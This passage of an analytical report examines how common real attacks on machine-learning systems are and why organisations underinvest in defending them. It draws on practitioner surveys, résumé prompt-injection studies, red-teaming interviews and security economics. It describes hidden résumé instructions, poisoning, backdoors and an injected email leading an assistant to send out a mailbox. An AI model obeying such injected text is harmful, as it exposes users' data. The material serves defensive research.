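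Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a model is only one part of a larger system, and an attacker has to get past the other parts too. Facebook's defences against spam have four layers. They check first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, and finally for forbidden content. Most academic attacks target the kind of model used in the last layer. An attacker who sent that model thousands of trial posts would look like a script and be stopped at the first layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get a different response next time. This account comes from Facebook and describes how the layers should work, but it shows that an academic attack on a lone classifier is very different from the spammer's task.

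They then argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders deal with the most common attacks first. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that many other, more common attacks already got past detection, and asked, "why prioritize this one?"

To find out what attackers do, the researchers examined a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers had to look through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unfamiliar to the detector, for instance because a company had a new logo. The 100 suspicious pages used crude tricks. Twenty-five altered the company's name in its logo, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it, and 16 left out the name. Phishers have used similar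 tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

However, this sample leaves out the most successful attacks. A perfect adversarial example would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have been among the uncertain cases. The researchers also admit that, without asking the attacker, they couldn't be sure how a particular page was made.

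The last case Apruzzese and colleagues discuss is a 2021 contest in which people altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers normally assume that the attack with the fewest queries takes the least effort. But the two-person team that won with 320 queries made its last submission on day 42, while the person who used 608 finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference in time, though 84 person-days against 12 is a factor of seven, and the winners had deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, a query count clearly leaves out most of the labour. At least two of the four teams relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than on gradients. The contest also gives some support to the opposite view, because one skilled person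 beat seven detectors in under two weeks.

Academic research has done little to study these attacks under real-world conditions. Of 88 papers on adversarial ML at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% studied only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system. Only three estimated the monetary cost of the attack or defence, and none counted human effort.

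Some industry predictions overestimated how common attacks on machine-learning systems would be. In 2020 Gartner forecast that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

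This evidence shows more about how attackers work than about how often they attack. Blurring a logo so that a classifier misses it is still evasion, and it sometimes worked. A company with a phishing detector can reasonably put off defending against gradient calculations, but it can't ignore evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ended their conference presentation of the paper by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

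### Attacks that 139 practitioners had seen

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times.

| Description | Participants |
|---|---|
| An attack on an ML system | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to ML | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
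| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on ML. Two reported self-driving vehicles that misread images, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. A third described job seekers who had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances, and a fourth wrote vaguely of systems retrained to give false outputs. The fifth gave the most detailed answer, about employees of a partner company who labelled training data and stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. They needed no mathematics to do this, and no security product would have stopped them.

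The count of five would fall to three (2% of the sample) without the two possible accidents, and rise to 14 (10%) if all nine unclear answers concerned real attacks on ML. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, in an answer about membership inference, one participant described preparation for evasion. Users had tried different comments to learn what set off the company's spam filters and then shared what they found. The sample also included 35 academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack.

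About half of the participants thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues had asked them about the most pressing security challenges in AI. They counted 21 mentions of attacks on ML, 35 of ordinary security problems and 52 of problems with data, such as leaks. One participant wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent".

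### Why practitioners called attacks irrelevant

Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked participants why it was or wasn't relevant to them. The table shows how often participants gave each of the main reasons for calling an attack irrelevant.

| Attack | Attacker lacks access | Wrong use case | Attacker has no motive | Other common reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
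| Poisoning | 14 | 9 | 8 | People check the data (5); another defence exists (5) |
| Evasion | 11 | 10 | 7 | Another defence exists (4); too hard (3) |
| Membership inference | 3 | 10 | 3 | The data are not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | 7 | 13 | 3 | Too hard (4); the model is soon out of date (3) |

Many of these reasons are good. One participant's organisation collected its training data in its own clinical studies, where an outsider would have little chance to interfere. Another organisation replaced its models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. In other answers, the participant seems to have misunderstood the attack. Five people dismissed evasion by talking about their training data, which evasion doesn't alter. A participant who worked with podcasts argued that an attacker would have to corrupt the audio at several distributors, but whoever makes a podcast controls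 the audio before any distributor receives it.

As a check, the researchers included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some participants were very concerned about it, but the sample as a whole rated it significantly less relevant than any of the real attacks. People who said they knew about adversarial ML were more worried than others about every real attack, but not about the fake one. So the participants' judgements are somewhat informative, even if a few people will worry about any attack a questionnaire lists.

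In the same survey, Grosse and colleagues counted up to seven safeguards for each organisation, including documentation, fail-safe plans and incident-response procedures. Participants reported more safeguards if someone had already circumvented their systems (p = 0.012), if they expected an attack (p = 0.013), or if their organisation had been using AI for longer (p = 0.004). Company size made no significant difference.

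This pattern fits the view that firms respond sensibly to risk. If they take precautions after an attack and few have suffered one, few will have taken precautions. But the link between precautions and past attacks could arise because companies with a procedure for handling incidents are more likely to notice them. It might also be chance, since the paper's summary table covers about thirty relationships, and one or two would probably have p-values below 0.05 even if none were real.

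That table also shows that the 40 participants who said they already knew about adversarial ML reported more safeguards than the other 99 (p = 0.0024). This is better evidence that knowledge and action go together than anything in the interviews and surveys of awareness. It doesn't show that the knowledge came first, since people may learn about these attacks because their employer already takes them seriously. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and nobody tested it.

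### How much access outsiders have

The most common reason practitioners gave for dismissing poisoning and evasion was that attackers lacked access. In their later survey, conducted between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and change in one of their AI projects, and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers.

In about a third of cases (32.8%), outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In a quarter, outsiders had no access at all, and in another quarter, respondents left some of the questions unanswered. The conditions for a "white-box" evasion attack, in which the attacker has the model itself, existed in only 4.1% of cases, while those for a "black-box" evasion attack, which needs no copy of the model, existed in 34.6%. The conditions for model stealing existed in 35.3% of cases, and those for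 membership inference in 37.3%.

Researchers and companies differ a great deal in how many trial inputs they allow the attacker:

| Inputs an outsider can send | Practitioners | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
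| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overestimates attackers, because most papers assume a number of queries that few companies allow. They are right about most companies, but about 29% of practitioners allowed at least 100 queries, including the sixth of the sample that had no limit. A system without a limit is open to every attack in the table, though a company can easily add a limit.

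On poisoning, 71.6% of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. But about 42% of those whose data was closed to outsiders had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it before the company collected it. This weakens the reason given by a participant in the earlier survey, that "No one can access the training samples". However, the attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and an attacker could rarely control that much of what a company collects. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) also adapted models made by other people, which could contain a backdoor even if no one had tampered with the company's own data.

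Knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to how much access outsiders had, probably because access depends on business needs. A company that sells predictions online has to let customers send inputs, even if its engineers understand model stealing well.

Grosse and colleagues found that all six attacks they studied were possible in practice, and they suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are on record. But they relied on what practitioners knew about their own systems, so they would have missed any access that the practitioners had overlooked. They also turned away people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their results provide little evidence about products like the assistant team's email tool.

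### Language models that read outside text

Most of the reasons in these surveys don't apply to the assistant team. Its tool is useful only because strangers can write to its users, so outsiders always have access. An attacker can write an injection in plain language without a copy of the model or any trial inputs. Tianlong Chen, a researcher on a large study of résumés, says in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) that TikTok and YouTube videos teach applicants how to hide text from human readers and that free templates will generate it. Attackers still prefer methods that take little effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues argued, but attacking the model now takes little effort too.

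The résumé figure that Loukides cited comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The researchers built two detectors. One looks for text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, then asks a language model whether someone hid it intentionally. The other compares an image of the page with the text extracted from the file to find words that a human reader wouldn't see.

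About 1% of the résumés, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden text of this kind. More than 90% of those had no explicit instructions, only things like lists of skills or invented experience. But Kingery writes, in an article published by Duke University, where some of the researchers work, that at least 1% contained "hidden instructions". A hidden list of skills gives the model false or exaggerated information but no instructions, so it is more like the innocent words that spammers add to their messages than like prompt injection.

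The job site Indeed monitors its own traffic and counts only résumés that try to instruct the model. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) put the share of such résumés at about 0.01% or more.

| What the researchers counted | Share of résumés | Number per million |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden text meant to influence software (hireEZ) | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| Hidden text with explicit instructions (hireEZ) | Under 0.1% | Under 1,000 |
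| Text that tries to instruct the model (Indeed) | At least 0.01% | At least 100 |

Even a rate of 0.01% would mean hundreds of attempts a day on the platforms Augey and colleagues describe, which process millions of résumés daily.

It is less clear whether the practice is spreading. Kingery reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, their share of all résumés jumped in 2024 and then fell slightly in the most recent year, while the number kept growing because hireEZ received more résumés. The number matters to a company that has to review suspicious files, but the share is a better guide to how common the trick is among applicants, and it doesn't show a sevenfold rise.

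These counts also don't show how much harm the hidden text does. For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it got anyone hired, and humans make the final decisions at hireEZ. Chen also told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments with added self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications. The text reliably moved candidates up the ranking when their résumés were of similar quality and few of them used it, but the advantage shrank rapidly as more candidates did the same.

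For a hiring platform, then, p is close to certainty and L is small, since one undeserving applicant on a shortlist wastes perhaps an hour of an employer's time. For the assistant team, L is large, since a successful injection could expose a customer's whole mailbox, but p is hard to estimate because nobody has published a comparable count for incoming email. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible against a major product. Other documented cases are scattered. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, recall that in 2025 some academics put instructions in their papers to influence AI-assisted peer review.

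Surveys of victims leave it unclear how often attacks happen in practice. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, most often prompt injection, leaked data or biased output. Some of these incidents may not have been attacks, since biased output needs no attacker and leaks often come from careless staff. Lakera also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells protection against prompt injection.

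The view largely holds for attacks that need gradients or large numbers of queries, but it is much weaker for language models that read outside text, because attackers no longer need special access or skill. A company can still argue that nobody has a motive to attack it, but it needs to consider everyone who can send it text, including job applicants, who don't think of themselves as attackers.

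### Few attacks, or few people looking

Both sides agree that there are few public reports of attacks on ML systems, but they disagree about what this means. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) had only 32 incidents after combining earlier reports with new ones, and many of those came from ordinary security failures.

An attack becomes a public report only if someone notices it, recognises it as deliberate and publishes it. If each step let through 10% of the attacks that reached it, a thousand attacks would produce one report, whereas at 90% they would produce 729. Nobody knows the real percentages, but there is some evidence about each.

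Some attacks are hard to notice because they look like ordinary use. Model stealing and membership inference consist of normal queries, and the system keeps working. Most of the engineers researchers have interviewed did not monitor for attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 practitioners in their survey to rate from 1 to 100 how easily they would detect an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and looked so much like guesses that the researchers discarded them.

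Even companies that look for attacks may use a tool that misses nearly all of them. Augey and colleagues ran several detectors on 168 real résumés that contained prompt injections. Two widely available models built to detect such injections caught two and three of them, respectively, while a simple list of forbidden phrases caught 62. A company that relied on one of those models might wrongly conclude that it was receiving almost no attacks.

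Telling whether someone caused an error deliberately is a separate difficulty. The participants with the self-driving vehicles saw the errors but couldn't say whether anyone had caused them. On publication, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) noted in *Position* that regulators would soon require AI safety incidents to be collected, but that nobody had proposed doing the same for security incidents. The existing incident databases depend on what outsiders happen to learn.

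Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that attackers usually want something, and someone tends to notice when they get it. A bank with a compromised fraud detector would lose money, and a provider with a poisoned spam filter would get complaints. Victims could fail to report such attacks or blame other causes, but it is hard to believe that thousands of attacks cause large losses every year without leaving more evidence. The argument is much weaker for model stealing and membership inference, where the victim may never notice a loss.

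Companies that look carefully tend to find attacks. In *Facebook Immune System*, an early account of the company's defences, Stein, Chen and Mangla wrote that popular websites were under attack "all the time" from well-funded groups with full-time skilled staff. The phishing detector, hireEZ and Indeed also faced real attempts at attack. But these companies look because they are obvious targets. Spammers want to reach Facebook's users, and applicants want jobs. Their experience shows what happens when many people have a motive and access, and does not establish that attacks are as frequent at a company that trains a model on its own clinical studies.

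A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, and almost no evidence that the kinds hardest to detect are rare. It also does not show that many attacks are hidden. Someone who claims that a company is being attacked without its knowledge still has to say who would want to attack it and how they would get in.

### Monitoring data that would settle it

Researchers could answer much of this question by checking a random sample of the inputs to ordinary companies' systems. They would have to include companies that have never reported a problem, and publish the results even if they found nothing. They would also have to draw the sample from all inputs, unlike the phishing study, which covered only those that had confused the detector.

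The samples would have to be large. If attacks make up a share p of inputs, a sample needs about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At Indeed's rate of 0.01%, that is 3/0.0001 = 30,000 inputs. Someone who checked 1,000 résumés would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attack, and could easily be reassured by finding none.

Researchers would also need to know how many attacks their detectors miss. They could mix in harmless test attacks and count how many the detector catches. If it caught 60 of 100 test attacks and also found 30 real ones, the best estimate of the total number of real attacks would be 30/0.6 = 50. The estimate would be too low if real attackers used methods that the tests didn't include, so researchers would have to keep updating the tests.

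A company needs different records to detect different attacks. To find poisoning, it needs to know who supplied each training example, so it can check whether a few accounts had an unusual influence on the model. The filter team could log which customers press the "not spam" button. Signs of model stealing might appear in the number and pattern of each account's queries. Membership inference may look so much like normal use that monitoring can't measure it, so a company would have to test how much its model reveals instead.

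Finally, the data would have to include what happened after each attempt. One injection that made the model send out a customer's files matters more than a thousand that it ignored. The assistant team could record each time its tool tried to send mail or open a file soon after reading a message from a stranger, and have someone check a sample. If months of these checks found no attacks, while the monitoring still flagged the team's own test messages, the team would have a much better reason to think itself safe than a lack of complaints.

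## The view that organisations give engineers no reason to act

Engineers mostly learn what their work requires and do what their managers ask for. On this view, many ML systems lack protection against attacks because almost nothing in the job calls for it. A data scientist's manager wants to know how accurate the model is and when it will be ready, not whether an attacker could fool it. The data scientist therefore has little reason to study attacks, and if she hears of one by chance, she has no time or budget to address it.

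On this view, engineers don't know about the weaknesses because their organisations give them no reason to learn. The lists of risks and the testing toolkits are free, and an engineer who needed them for a project could find them in an afternoon. Research on ordinary software also supports this view. The students Naiakshina and colleagues studied attended to security when someone told them to, as did Microsoft's programmers in 2002. If ML engineers behave similarly, teaching them about security will change little until managers ask for it too.

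### What 21 practitioners had to learn

The most detailed evidence comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The researchers interviewed 21 people who built predictive models for companies or prepared the data for them, in fields from banking to oil and gas. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so it did not favour people who already cared about them. The interviewers first asked about each person's training and current project, to see whether anyone would bring up security unprompted.

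Nearly half of the Upwork participants did not know about attacks on ML, and only one had put a defence in place. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 24% did not know about such attacks, but those participants had volunteered for a study of security. The difference suggests that such volunteers know more than their colleagues, though 21 people are too few to show how much more.

Participants said that ML produces more new knowledge than anyone can follow, so they learned what a project, a compulsory training course or a degree required. These requirements almost never included attacks on ML. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled a project that explicitly took attacks into account. This participant saw them "all the time" but said they sounded like "a boogeyman to a lot of engineers". Even the contractor's clients often did not ask for protection, and the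 team had to insist on it.

Compulsory training covered ordinary office security, such as not writing passwords on sticky notes. One participant had taken data privacy courses only because big clients wanted to see the certificates. Clients can make engineers study a subject, but Mink and colleagues knew of no ML security certificate that a client could have demanded in 2023. Three participants had encountered ML security at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence concretely.

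The others who knew about the attacks had mostly come across them in research papers, blogs or podcasts. Papers took too much time, and the contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them. Podcasts were easy to follow but focused on the attacks and left out the remedies. With other ML topics, participants often read a blog post first and then studied the subject properly, but nobody reported doing that with attacks. Mink and colleagues suggest that the topic seemed irrelevant to participants' jobs or that the posts did not link to anything more useful. The first explanation fits this view well, since the same people were willing to study subjects that their work required.

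Participants' companies held programming contests and lunchtime talks to spread ideas between teams, but no participant remembered one about attacks on ML or one that the security team had attended.

### How they judged the risk

All the participants who trained models had to measure the models' performance, but only one tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. Some unintentionally ran tests that came close to attack testing. One data scientist told colleagues to give a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. They were looking for accidental errors, and Mink and colleagues doubt that such tests would reveal attacks that use gradients. However, a colleague trying to break a model might well discover the crude tricks that Apruzzese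 and colleagues found on real phishing pages.

The monitoring that participants did have would catch only some attacks. One participant compared incoming data with data from a month earlier, which might reveal large-scale poisoning but not a single doctored input. Another waited for clients to report errors, so an attack would have to do visible damage before anyone looked for it.

Several participants had a mistaken threat model, or idea of what an attacker would need. One thought an attacker could use adversarial examples only after breaking into the company's computers, but the company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, and that access was enough. Another worked on models trained on sensitive financial data and relied on the security team as "a first line of defense". That team could keep intruders out of the network, but a dishonest client could still extract information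 through the queries clients were allowed to make.

These mistakes come from a lack of knowledge as much as a lack of motivation. Participants made some of them during the interviews, just after the researchers had defined the attacks and given examples, and only a detailed discussion cleared them up. A manager who simply ordered these participants to secure their models would have got the wrong defences.

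### Why those who knew did not act

A backdoor enters with the training data and its effect appears only when the model is in use, so someone has to catch it while preparing the data or training the model. In many companies a different team handles each stage. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they did not know how their data had been collected or checked, and a data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. Some assumed data was safe because it came from a client or inside the company. Security staff were often just as distant from the machine-learning teams, and one manager said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds".

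When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting the models, participants often named someone else.

| Participant's work | Who was responsible, in the participant's view |
|---|---|
| Predicting property values | Web developers, if an attack caused a bug |
| Forecasting for a government finance body | Security or IT staff |
| Logistics and text analysis | The security programmer |
| Classifying people who answer surveys | The owner of the company |
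| Summarising documents | Nobody in particular |

These answers would not matter if the security programmer or the web developers had agreed that the job was theirs, but they may never have heard of the attacks. Some firms in the Microsoft interviews had similarly passed the problem to their vendors. Only one participant had a team dedicated to attacks on ML.

A few participants acted without being told to. The participant who classified survey respondents had removed private information from the data "not because anyone asked me to", and another spoke of a code of honour. Conscience can motivate people to act, but a company that relies on an employee's conscience will lose that protection when the employee leaves.

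Those who wanted a defence then had to compete for time and money. One participant said projects were too short to leave time or energy for security. The contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year, which only a large organisation could consider. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant said a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy because errors cost it money. Another thought customers would accept some loss if an attack could ruin the whole project.

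None of the 21 knew of a toolkit for testing or defending models, though several such toolkits had been free for years. Many said they would first look for a defence in the ML library or cloud service they already used. This is sensible for a busy engineer, and it means the makers of a few popular libraries could reach many people who will never look for a security tool.

### What the interviews can show

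Mink and colleagues set out to identify obstacles rather than measure how common they were, and they warn that people on Upwork may not represent the whole profession. Freelancers have reasons to do only what a client has asked for, since the client pays for an agreed task and may never introduce them to its security staff. The sample may therefore exaggerate how isolated engineers are. Still, participants worked under a range of employment arrangements, and several described work inside large organisations such as a bank and a postal service.

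Research on other neglected duties has found similar obstacles. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) summarises studies of fairness and accountability in ML, in which teams shared responsibility so widely that nobody clearly held it, had poorly aligned incentives, and applied ethical checks late. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies and reports limited training and uneven support from employers. Customers can be treated unfairly without any attacker, and engineers can recognise the problem without knowing about gradients. If engineers neglect it for the same reasons they neglect security, technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

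The defence contractor is the most revealing case, but it supports two explanations. This participant had security requirements, expert colleagues and probably the only defence in use in the sample, although Mink and colleagues do not identify who had it. The job included security because the team regularly faced attackers. Other employers may demand nothing because nobody attacks them, in which case their engineers are right to spend their time elsewhere. To show that a company's incentives are at fault, supporters of this view need cases where the company knows about the risk and does nothing, or where it ignores harm because someone else suffers it.

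### Who is accountable for AI security

Zeltser and Sounil Yu's survey, published in September 2026 as the *AI Security Decisions Report*, contains some evidence of the first kind. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser had invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously and pass the survey on to a peer. People who respond to such an invitation probably work at better-organised companies than most, so the gaps they report are likely to be wider elsewhere.

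The chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership most often had primary accountability, but at fewer than half of the organisations. Zeltser reports that one respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not settled the matter. An engineer with a security concern about an AI system therefore had no single person to take it to in a quarter of cases.

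The survey also asked which AI assets had a "dedicated control", a protection set up specifically for that asset. The parts of AI agents least likely to have one were the software that connects the model to its tools, the credentials the agent uses, and the prompts, documents and memory it works from. Yet respondents most often named the credentials and the working data as their biggest worries. For the assistant team, these would be the tool's access to the mailbox and the emails it reads. This is fairly good evidence that people can recognise a risk without their organisation acting on it.

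The lack of a dedicated control does not always mean the lack of a defence, which weakens the case for this view. Most respondents relied on general security tools, some of which may cover agents well, though Zeltser suspects that existing controls have not caught up.

Respondents whose organisations had not settled who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser cautions that the group without a settled owner was small. It had about 38 people (one-eighth of 300), so the ratio is imprecise. Invented counts can illustrate this. If 12 of 40 respondents without an owner had no controls (30%), against 20 of 140 with an accountable CISO (14%), the ratio would be 2.1, but the data would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.1 and 3.9.

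A larger survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search asked about AI governance, which covers much more than attacks. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that between 15% and 19% of CISOs said no single executive was accountable, with little difference between small and large companies. At companies with revenue below $1 billion, the accountable executive was most often the CISO (26%). At those with $10 billion or more, it was most often a head of AI (22%), and the CISO had the role at only 7%, about five of the 73 companies in that group. Large firms therefore often give the job to someone whose main task may be to get AI into use.

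An organisation can also have an AI policy without testing the systems it covers. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems. If both figures describe the same group, at least 37% had a policy but had tested nothing (66 + 71 − 100). A policy costs little to write and is easy to show to a board or a customer, while testing takes specialists' time and may reveal problems that are expensive to fix.

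### When a test finds something

Companies that do pay for tests sometimes discourage the testers from finding much. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding could delay the launch and force developers to redo months of work.

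One participant worked for an outside firm that tested clients' systems. On the fifth day of a test, the participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another participant tested weather-forecasting software and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied data to the AI system. Managers at first liked the red team's fake disaster reports, which they thought might attract attention on social media. When they saw how serious the flaw was, they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

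Staffing also showed that the organisations valued their engineers more than their red teams. One government project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns, who had little standing to tell a product director to postpone a release. Some teams only checked whether a chatbot would repeat words from a list of forbidden terms. An engineer at an online shop told the researchers that her company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

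Most of this work concerned offensive or false output, and Ren and colleagues excluded testers whose work did not involve harm to users. Five of the 17 participants were university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Junior testers may not know why a manager stopped a test, and there can be good reasons, such as a risk to a live service. But their accounts reveal a problem that the Upwork interviews could not, because hardly anyone interviewed there had tested for attacks. An order to look for weaknesses gives testers a reason to act, but the people who have to meet the release date still benefit if the testers find nothing.

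Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes cost less and findings are less embarrassing. For example, the assistant team could test its tool with hostile emails before building automatic replies, rather than after the sales staff have promised them to customers.

### Who pays for an attack

A company can also have clear lines of responsibility, fully understand its risks and still leave a system exposed, because much of the damage would fall on other people. Economists have studied this problem in computer security for more than twenty years. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failings. In *The Threat*, he described the basic problem as one in which Alice guards a system and Bob pays when it fails.

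Cash machines are a standard example. According to Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, weak regulation in Britain and the Netherlands let banks pass the cost of fraud on to their customers, so the banks had too little reason to secure the machines. Hospital record systems had good billing features but poor privacy because administrators, rather than patients, chose them.

In an invented example, a company runs an ML system with a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cause $1 million of damage. The company would bear $200,000 of this, and its customers and other outsiders would bear the rest. A measure that costs $8,000 a year would cut the chance of an attack to 1%.

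| | Company | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one attack | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without the measure (2%) | $4,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the measure (1%) | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly gain from the measure | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain minus the cost, which the company pays | −$6,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

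The measure costs $8,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected damage to society as a whole, so society would be better off with it. But the company would gain only $2,000, so it does not buy the measure. This decision does not come from ignorance or carelessness, so a course on ML security would not change it. The company would buy the measure if it had to bear more than 80% of the damage, or if the yearly chance of an attack rose above 8%.

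In principle, the outsiders could pay the company to act. If they contributed $7,000 a year, each side would be $1,000 better off. But there are usually too many of them to organise, most don't know they are at risk, and they can't easily check whether the company has done the work.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) adds outsiders' losses to the company's expected loss pL, giving a total of (1 + e)pL. L is the company's own loss, and e is the outsiders' loss as a multiple of L. In the example, e = 800,000/200,000 = 4, so the total expected loss is five times the company's own. The paper argues that e matters especially for AI agents with access to several systems, because a breach can spread to customers and partners. If a hostile message made the assistant team's tool send out a customer's mailbox, the leak would expose the secrets of the customer and everyone who had written to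 it, while the team's employer might lose only one contract.

Outsiders' losses also matter less to a company when nobody can trace them to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that companies that invest heavily may fall behind competitors. A patient whose diagnosis leaks through membership inference may never learn which hospital's model revealed it. By contrast, the filter team's customers would notice missing mail within days and complain to the provider, so it would bear more of the loss from poisoning.

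If this theory is right, companies should care most about attacks that hurt them directly. The disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied only partly fit this prediction, since vendors accepted reports of data leaks, which harm customers, as readily as reports of model stealing. Data leaks presumably also hurt the vendor through lost business, bad publicity or legal duties. The share of the harm that falls on outsiders therefore varies by attack, and nobody has measured it for ML systems in general.

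### When one company's defences affect another's

Poor security at one company can also endanger others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on Kunreuther and Heal (2003), who showed that companies invest too little when one company's weakness raises the risk to others. A company that blocked the self-spreading email described by Greshake and colleagues would also protect its correspondents, but would receive no payment for doing so.

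Under other conditions, companies can spend too much on defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who chooses the most rewarding target, based on its value and weakness. Each company's defences then push the attacker towards another company, and companies compete to avoid being the next choice. The paper also argues, less formally, that the same companies would invest too little in sharing signs of attack, even though sharing would help all of them.

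Which model applies depends on how many targets an attacker can pursue at once. A skilled group that spends months on each bank can attack only a few, so it may turn to another if the first improves its defences. Someone who can send the same hidden instruction to a million inboxes can target them all, so protecting one does not put the others in greater danger. The argument that organisations invest too little is therefore stronger for prompt injection that can be spread widely with little effort than for laborious attacks on a single company's model.

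### Whether naming an owner would help

Zeltser advises organisations without an accountable leader to start by appointing one. The link between ownership and controls does not show that this would work. A company that takes AI security seriously is likely both to name an owner and to buy protection, and a large security budget could lead to both. An owner may also know about more controls and report them. To find out whether the appointment itself helps, researchers would have to follow similar companies over time and compare those that named an owner with those that did not.

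Other surveys of executives have the same weakness. Security Today (2026) reports that 80% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years rated their senior leaders' understanding of it as fair or good, compared with 48% of the pessimists. Well-informed leaders may make a CISO's work easier, but CISOs whose work is going well may also rate their leaders more generously.

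An owner also needs authority. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies may blame CISOs for AI incidents they had no power to prevent. Mink and colleagues suggest "champions", enthusiasts within an ML team who encourage colleagues to think about security. Champions have worked in ordinary software development, but *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* describes similar informal champions for legal compliance who typically lacked resources and formal authority. Mink and colleagues also want companies to assign security tasks explicitly and set aside time for them, since employees tend to put off anything that is nobody's official job.

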